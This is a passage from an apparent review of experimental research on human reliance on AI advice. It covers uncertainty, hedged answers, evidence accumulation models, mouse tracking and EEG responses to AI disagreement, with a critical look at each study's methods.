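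Participants answered aloud and wrote their answers privately. With the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without reasons. People apparently went along with the human group to avoid standing out. They had less reason to pretend with the AI, so those who followed its reasoning had probably been persuaded.

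Venerina and colleagues expected contradictory advice to create internal conflict. They looked for it in people's mood and reported workload, although workload is not the same as conflict. Mood worsened by a similar amount in every group, including the one that received no advice. Workload scores averaged 247 with the bare AI, 276 with the human group and 279 with the AI that gave reasons. The printed test statistic and p-value for these differences don't match, but neither would make the result significant. With about 41 people per group, the study could easily have missed differences of this size (about 0.3 standard deviations).

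The experiment is better evidence about disagreement than about moral uncertainty. The researchers chose advice that would clash with most participants' beliefs, and many of them may have been quite sure of their answers.

### When the machine reports its own doubt

A system's estimate of a house price can be uncertain for two reasons. Two houses that look identical in the data may sell for different amounts by chance, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Or the system may have been trained on too few similar houses to make a good estimate, which they call epistemic uncertainty. More examples can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

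Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people respond differently to uncertainty from chance than to uncertainty from gaps in an AI's knowledge. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from an AI for each house and gave a final estimate. The range extended between 3% and 90% either side of the AI's central figure. Half of the participants learned that its width reflected chance, and the other half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge.

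People relied less on the AI as the range widened. The table gives the weight of advice implied by the researchers' statistical model when someone's first estimate lay outside the range.

| Range around the AI's figure | Due to chance | Due to gaps in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ±90% | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Reliance appears to fall faster when the AI lacks knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). People whose first estimate lay inside the range put a weight of only about 0.3 on the advice for most range widths, because it gave them little reason to change their estimate. Vague advice seems less accurate, but it also contradicts people less often, because a wide range is more likely to contain their first estimate.

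In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. Some saw only the range, while others also learned whether each kind of uncertainty was very low, low, high or very high. The extra information did not reliably change the average weight people gave the advice (0.45 with it, 0.48 without). Among those who received it, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both kinds were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. At least half of the responses ignored the advice completely when both were very high. Responses to chance and to gaps in knowledge did not differ reliably at any level, although samples this small could miss a modest difference.

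Ideally, people would treat the two differently. In the earlier example, the doctor and the tool are equally good at estimating how long a patient will need off work, so the tool's best weight is 0.5. If chance makes that time vary by another 20 days, both estimates get worse by the same amount and the best weight is still 0.5. But if gaps in the tool's knowledge double its typical error, the best weight falls to 0.2. A doctor who cuts her reliance equally in both cases is blaming the tool for bad luck that would have made her own estimate worse too.

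Holstein and colleagues' participants may not have made this mistake, though. In the first experiment, the researchers set the AI's central figure further from the true price when the range was wider, whichever explanation they gave. With a range of ±60%, the central figure was about 45% off. Relying less on wide ranges was therefore sensible under both explanations.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested uncertainty expressed in words instead of numbers. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers picked questions so that half of the answers were wrong. For two of the groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge.

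| | No AI | AI, no hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Intention to use the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People who saw the personal hedge agreed with the AI less, answered more accurately and were less inclined to use it than people who saw no hedges. Their belief in its trustworthiness hardly differed. The impersonal hedge had no reliable effect in this comparison.

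That does not show that the personal wording works better. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge reliably lowered agreement (from 85% to 71%), but the drop with the personal hedge (from 80% to 73%) was not reliable.

The hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, yet people who saw them caught more errors. The published averages imply that the personal hedge cut agreement with wrong answers from roughly two-thirds to about half, while agreement with right ones stayed above 90%. Some participants wrote that a hedge had prompted them to open the links or search the web. But people who saw hedges were no more accurate than people who had no AI. Current systems make fewer mistakes than this one did, so such checks have fewer errors to catch.

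### Which kinds of uncertainty change reliance?

Of the kinds of uncertainty studied here, only uncertainty reported by the machine lowers reliance fairly consistently. Unpredictable outcomes can raise or lower reliance, perhaps depending on whether people care more about being exactly right or about long-run results, and on how often they have seen the machine make mistakes.

| What is uncertain | Effect on reliance |
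|---|---|
| The person's own answer | Usually raises it |
| The outcome | Lowered it in Dietvorst and Bharti's choices between forecasters; raised it on average in the bread shop, but less as the rounds went on |
| The moral question | Unknown, because the experiments did not vary how uncertain the question was |
| The machine's answer | Lowers it when the machine states its doubt in numbers, and often when it does so in words |
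| Whether the machine's doubt comes from chance or from gaps in its knowledge | No reliable difference |

Several of these uncertainties can change together. If a blurred X-ray makes a doctor less sure and also lowers the tool's reported confidence, the two effects on her reliance may cancel out.

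## What do response times, mouse movements and brain signals show?

Ratings and choices record only the outcome of a decision. If two doctors accept an AI tool's mark on an X-ray, one immediately and the other after nearly rejecting it, their answers will look identical. Response times, mouse paths and brain recordings can sometimes distinguish these cases because they track a decision while it is being made.

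### Slow from doubt or slow from caution

In evidence accumulation models, evidence builds up at some rate until it reaches a threshold, and then the person responds. The model that Janczyk and colleagues review for Stroop-like tasks is of this kind. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that experimenters can raise the threshold by asking people to be accurate rather than fast, and raise the rate by making the options easier to tell apart.

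A slower response time alone can't show whether the doctor had weaker evidence or was more careful. Suppose she needs 100 units of evidence and gathers 50 per second, so she answers after 2 seconds. If the film is blurred and she gathers only 40 per second, she takes 2.5 seconds. She also takes 2.5 seconds if the film is clear but she waits for 125 units.

Her errors can. In the simplest version with random noise, a running total starts at zero and ends at +b (the right answer) or −b (the wrong one). If evidence for the right answer builds at an average rate r, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

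chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2rb))

average decision time = (b / r) × tanh(rb)

| | Rate (r) | Threshold (b) | Average decision time | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual decision | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 seconds | 95% |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 seconds | 82% |
| More caution | 1 | 2 | 1.9 seconds | 98% |

Weaker evidence and greater caution slow a doctor equally, but weaker evidence makes her less accurate while greater caution makes her more accurate. Researchers therefore fit these models to choices and response times together. They also estimate how long she takes to see the film and press a key, and whether she starts closer to one answer. If she expects the tool to be right, for example, she needs less evidence to agree with it than to disagree.

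### Are people more cautious with an algorithm's advice?

Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, used such a model to study advice about X-rays. In each of two online experiments, 46 people twice judged 196 X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet, half of which had fractures. A verdict appeared above each image, and people pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. In one block the verdict supposedly came from an AI, and in the other it came from earlier participants (first experiment) or trained radiologists (second experiment). The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

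People responded more slowly to the AI's advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds in the second. In the first, labelling advice as the AI's did not reliably change how often people agreed with it. They accepted 82% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice. In the second, they accepted correct advice that a bone was intact slightly less often from the AI (88%) than from the radiologists (92%).

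The table shows the estimated distance to the threshold for human advice, then for AI advice. The percentage is the model's estimated probability that the distance was greater for AI advice.

| Advice and response | Other participants → AI | Radiologists → AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, agreed | 3.51 → 3.90 (99%) | 4.18 → 4.37 (82%) |
| Correct advice, disagreed | 3.68 → 3.83 (82%) | 3.13 → 3.01 (31%) |
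| Wrong advice, agreed | 2.58 → 2.84 (94%) | 2.90 → 3.03 (70%) |
| Wrong advice, disagreed | 4.43 → 4.57 (93%) | 4.23 → 4.43 (83%) |

The difference in the first row accounts well for the slower responses. When people correctly agreed with the AI, they had to accumulate 0.39 more units of evidence before responding, which takes roughly a tenth of a second at about 4 units per second. The rate at which evidence built up did not differ between the advisors in either experiment. Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that people treat an algorithm's advice more cautiously, not that they find it less informative.

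The evidence for this is much weaker in the second experiment, where no probability reaches 90% and one indicates the opposite effect. People also accepted correct advice slightly less often from the AI than from the radiologists, although greater caution should have made them better at accepting it.

A more basic problem is that the model lets the threshold depend on whether the advice was right. The threshold for agreeing with other participants was 3.51 when their advice was right and 2.58 when it was wrong, a much larger gap than the one between human and AI advice. People can't lower their threshold for wrong advice unless they already know it is wrong, so the threshold probably reflects something besides caution.

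Van Maanen and colleagues use "algorithm aversion" to mean slower responses, not less use of a machine's advice, which the first experiment did not find. A higher threshold for both agreeing and disagreeing makes people slower to accept or reject advice. The experiments compared two labels but did not vary how torn people were, so they cannot show whether conflict caused the caution.

Another study, on a different question, found a difference mainly in rate rather than caution. In *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), 102 Colombian students read 30 imaginary situations and moved a slider towards an AI or a human to show whom they would rather ask. Evidence built towards the AI in factual situations (average rate −1.26, where negative values favour the AI) and towards the human in social ones (0.70). The starting point was close to neutral, and caution differed only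 modestly.

These students chose an advisor without receiving any advice, so the result concerns preference rather than reliance. The rate also correlated at 0.74 with how far people moved the slider, which the researchers take as support for their model. But the slider's position determined which choice went into the model, so some of that correlation was inevitable.

### Does advice supply an answer or suppress its rival?

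In air traffic control, "conflict" means that two aircraft are going to come too close. Many papers on "conflict detection" use the word this way, and they turn up in searches for research on cognitive conflict and automation. A participant who answers "conflict" in these experiments is making a judgment about the aircraft and may be completely sure of it.

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021), 24 people judged whether pairs of aircraft approaching an intersection would pass within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. They had eight seconds for each judgement. Each person made 2,400 judgements over two days, half alone and half with an automated aid that was right 90% of the time.

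The researchers used a race model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and the person chooses the first answer to reach its threshold. Advice can make evidence build up faster for the answer it recommends, which they call excitation, or more slowly for the other answer, which they call inhibition.

Suppose two aircraft will come too close. Without advice, evidence for "too close" builds at 50 units per second and evidence for "safe" at 30. Both have a threshold of 100, so the right answer takes 2 seconds on average.

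| Advice | Excitation of 10 units per second | Inhibition of 15 units per second |
|---|---|---|
| "Too close" (right) | "Too close" rises to 60, so the right answer takes 1.7 seconds | "Safe" falls to 15, so the right answer still takes 2 seconds but rarely loses |
| "Safe" (wrong) | "Safe" rises to 40, so the right answer takes 2 seconds but loses more often | "Too close" falls to 35, so the right answer takes 2.9 seconds and loses more often |

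The results looked much more like inhibition than excitation. Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94% without making people faster. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 89% to 73%, and people who still answered correctly took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02. The fitted model also gave stronger evidence for inhibition, with effects 10 to 13 times as large as the uncertainty in their estimates, compared with 2 to 3 times for excitation. Thresholds hardly changed.

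Inhibition gives people some protection from over-reliance. Slowing one answer can't make the other reach its threshold, so they still have to look at the aircraft. Even so, wrong advice raised their error rate from 11% to 27%. Overall, they were right about 92% of the time with the aid, slightly more often than either they or the aid alone.

The payment scheme may have encouraged this way of using advice. The penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation was nine times the penalty for rejecting a correct one. Someone who followed the aid on all 600 trials of a block would have gained 540 points, lost 540 and earned no bonus. Participants did not know the exact figures, but the researchers had warned them that accepting wrong advice would be penalized much more heavily. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that people might use advice differently if the penalty for accepting wrong advice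 were smaller.

A follow-up by Strickland, Boag and colleagues, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People treated the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for an answer. They also trusted the 95% aid more, and those whose decisions drew more directly on the advice tended to report greater trust. According to the 2026 guide's summary of this research, people mostly use inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better.

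This suggests how a machine's advice might settle a conflict. If the doctor can't decide between a fracture and a blood vessel, a mark from a mediocre tool may weaken the blood-vessel reading without strengthening the fracture reading. She would still need to find the fracture on the film. If she considers the tool better than herself, its mark could count as evidence of a fracture and might be enough for her to stop looking.

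The air traffic experiments don't test this prediction, because the advice was on the screen from the start and they did not vary how strongly the two answers competed before people saw it. When the advice was wrong, the aircraft and the aid pointed to different answers. Strickland and colleagues compare this to the Stroop task, where a mismatched word slows people much more than a matching word speeds them up. But people should ignore the word in a Stroop task, whereas the aid was usually right. The slower responses show how contradictory advice affects a decision, but they don't show whether conflict changes the way people use advice.

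### Mouse paths when people follow advice

Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues (2026), in *I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, tracked mouse movements during 900 decisions by 50 people in a laboratory. When people relied on human advice, their mouse paths diverged more and they responded later, while the opposite was true when they relied on algorithmic advice.

If a bent mouse path is a sign of conflict, people were less conflicted when they followed the algorithm than when they followed a human. That seems to count against the idea that people turn to a machine when they are torn. But the paths would also be straight if people were torn before they saw the advice and the algorithm's answer resolved the conflict so quickly that they moved directly to it. The same is true if they copied the algorithm to save effort, or followed it mainly when they already agreed with it.

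Wohlschlegel and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people revise their beliefs more when they rely on a human than when they rely on an algorithm. On this view, a bent mouse path shows a person changing her mind, and a straight path to the algorithm's answer shows that she accepted it without learning much from it. This could explain why people react more harshly when an algorithm errs than when a human does. The mouse paths fit this explanation, but a bent path could also come from hesitating over which button to press.

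Another weakness of the comparison is that people chose when to rely on the advice. Suppose they followed the algorithm only on easy questions but followed humans on hard ones as well. Their paths would bend more with human advice even if the source had no effect on how they made any particular decision. Each person also made only 18 decisions. If half came with each kind of advice and people relied on it half the time, each person contributed only four or five paths to each side of the comparison.

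The response times seem to contradict those of van Maanen and colleagues, whose participants were slower with AI advice, but the two results may be compatible because van Maanen's comparison includes decisions to reject the advice. People could examine an algorithm's advice more carefully on average and still be quick when they follow it.

### What the brain does when an AI disagrees

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. The signal from a single trial is mostly noise, so researchers average many trials aligned to the same event. In this average, the N2 is a dip about 200 to 350 milliseconds after the event, which researchers often link to conflict or violated expectations. The P3 is a later rise with two parts. The P3a is associated with a shift of attention to something unexpected, and the P3b with updating what one has in mind.

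In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 34 people as they judged whether 560 faces were photographs of real people or AI-generated fakes. An icon showed each person's answer, and 0.3 seconds later another icon showed what was supposedly an AI's independent verdict. In fact, a program agreed with the person on 75% of trials and disagreed on the other 25%, chosen at random. After every 28 faces, people rated the AI's reliability from 0% to 100%.

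| Wave | Peak after the AI's answer | Disagreement minus agreement, in microvolts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 292 milliseconds | −1.34 | −2.48 to −0.09 |
| P3a | 460 milliseconds | 1.83 | −0.15 to 4.19 |
| P3b | 700 milliseconds | 3.08 | 1.14 to 4.94 |

The brain clearly responded differently to disagreement than to agreement. The P3b provides the strongest evidence, while the interval for the P3a includes zero. It is less clear that the difference reflects conflict, because agreement was three times as common as disagreement, and rare events tend to produce a larger P3 whatever they mean. Disagreement also put two colours on the screen, because the icons were blue for "real" and yellow for "fake". An experimenter could separate these causes by having the AI disagree half the time and showing its answers in a single colour.

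The N2 also depended on what the person had just answered. When people had judged a face fake, disagreement lowered the voltage by 1.74 microvolts at 360 milliseconds, but when they had judged a face real, there was no reliable dip. If the N2 reflected only a clash between two answers, it should have appeared in both cases.

### Activity before the AI's answer

The most surprising result is that changes in a person's reliability ratings from one block of 28 faces to the next correlated with her brain activity while she was looking at the faces, before she answered and before the AI's verdict appeared. The link was strongest on trials where she judged a face real and the AI agreed. Roeder and colleagues illustrate the link with one electrode at one moment, where more activity went with rising ratings in 25 people and with falling ratings in 9.

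People rated the AI after 28 verdicts, and the researchers then compared those ratings with activity from throughout the block, so the finding does not mean that people changed their trust before the AI had answered. Roeder and colleagues suggest that people drew on their confidence in their own judgements when they rated the AI. This is plausible, since the AI disagreed on exactly 7 of the 28 faces in every block, so people had no reason to change their ratings based on how often it agreed with them. The ratings would also depend on self-confidence if, as Pescetelli and Yeung propose, disagreement counts for more when people feel sure.

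But Roeder and colleagues did not measure self-confidence. Alertness could also explain this, because tired participants might look at the faces less attentively and rate the AI differently. In their published reply to reviewers, the researchers describe this part of the analysis as largely exploratory. They had tentatively expected the ratings to correlate with the P3, after the AI's answer, but found the opposite.

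The main difference between disagreement and agreement spanned a period that began 176 milliseconds before the AI's verdict appeared. The disagreements were random, so people could not have known at that point whether the AI would disagree. The timing is uncertain because the method is not designed to show exactly when an effect starts, and filtering can spread a signal backwards in time. In a stricter test, the differences came after the verdict.

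### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published three reviews with the paper, and its editors called the experimental design incomplete. One reviewer objected that the AI's answer had no effect on the participant's decision, so the two were not really cooperating. Another pointed out that the disagreements contained no information, because the program produced them at random from the person's own answers. The third noted that the study did not compare the AI's advice with advice from a human, so the brain responses may not be specific to AI.

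Two of the reviewers also worried about accuracy, which averaged 50%, the same as guessing, so some people may have been pressing keys without trying. Roeder and colleagues reply that the fake faces came from a set that people generally cannot tell from real ones, and that interviews after the experiment suggested everyone took the task seriously. They also argue that accuracy matters less than whether people believed the AI was giving its own opinion. That is reasonable for studying reactions to disagreement. The low accuracy is a bigger problem for claims about trust, since people who know they are guessing have little basis for judging whether the AI is any good.

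The first objection matters most for reliance. Participants could not change their answers after seeing the AI's, so the experiment measured how reliable people thought the AI was, but not how much they relied on it.

EEG may be more useful for other questions, such as whether someone who accepts an AI's answer has also stopped doing the task herself. Neither her rating nor her choice would reveal this. *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention* (Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese, 2026) proposes two different signals that might show it, one for where people direct their attention and another for how much they are holding in working memory.

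### From traces of conflict to its effect on reliance

Response times, mouse movements and brain signals can reveal differences that don't appear in people's choices. Van Maanen's participants, for example, took longer over the AI's advice but accepted it just as often. None of the experiments shows that conflict causes reliance, because none made some people more torn than others before giving them the same advice. A correlation between these measures and reliance would not show this either. If doctors with bent mouse paths switched to the tool's answer more often, the reason might be that their films were harder to read.

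Response times and mouse paths could instead serve as checks in an experiment that compares doctors who are torn between answers with doctors who have no idea, on equally hard films. Researchers would record both measures during the first answer and then compare how often each group switched answers.

Response time could mislead even as a check. Suppose a doctor answers when the evidence reaches a threshold of 100 units. A film that strongly supports both readings, leaving the doctor torn, might supply 40 units per second for each. A film that supports neither well, leaving the doctor with no idea, might supply 20. In a simple race, the torn doctor answers after about 2.5 seconds and the doctor with no idea after about 5. In a model with a single running total, only the difference between the readings counts, and it is zero for both films, so both doctors are equally slow. If strong readings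 also suppress each other, the torn doctor slows down by an amount that depends on the strength of the suppression. An experimenter who picked the slowest answers to find torn doctors could therefore end up with doctors who had no idea.
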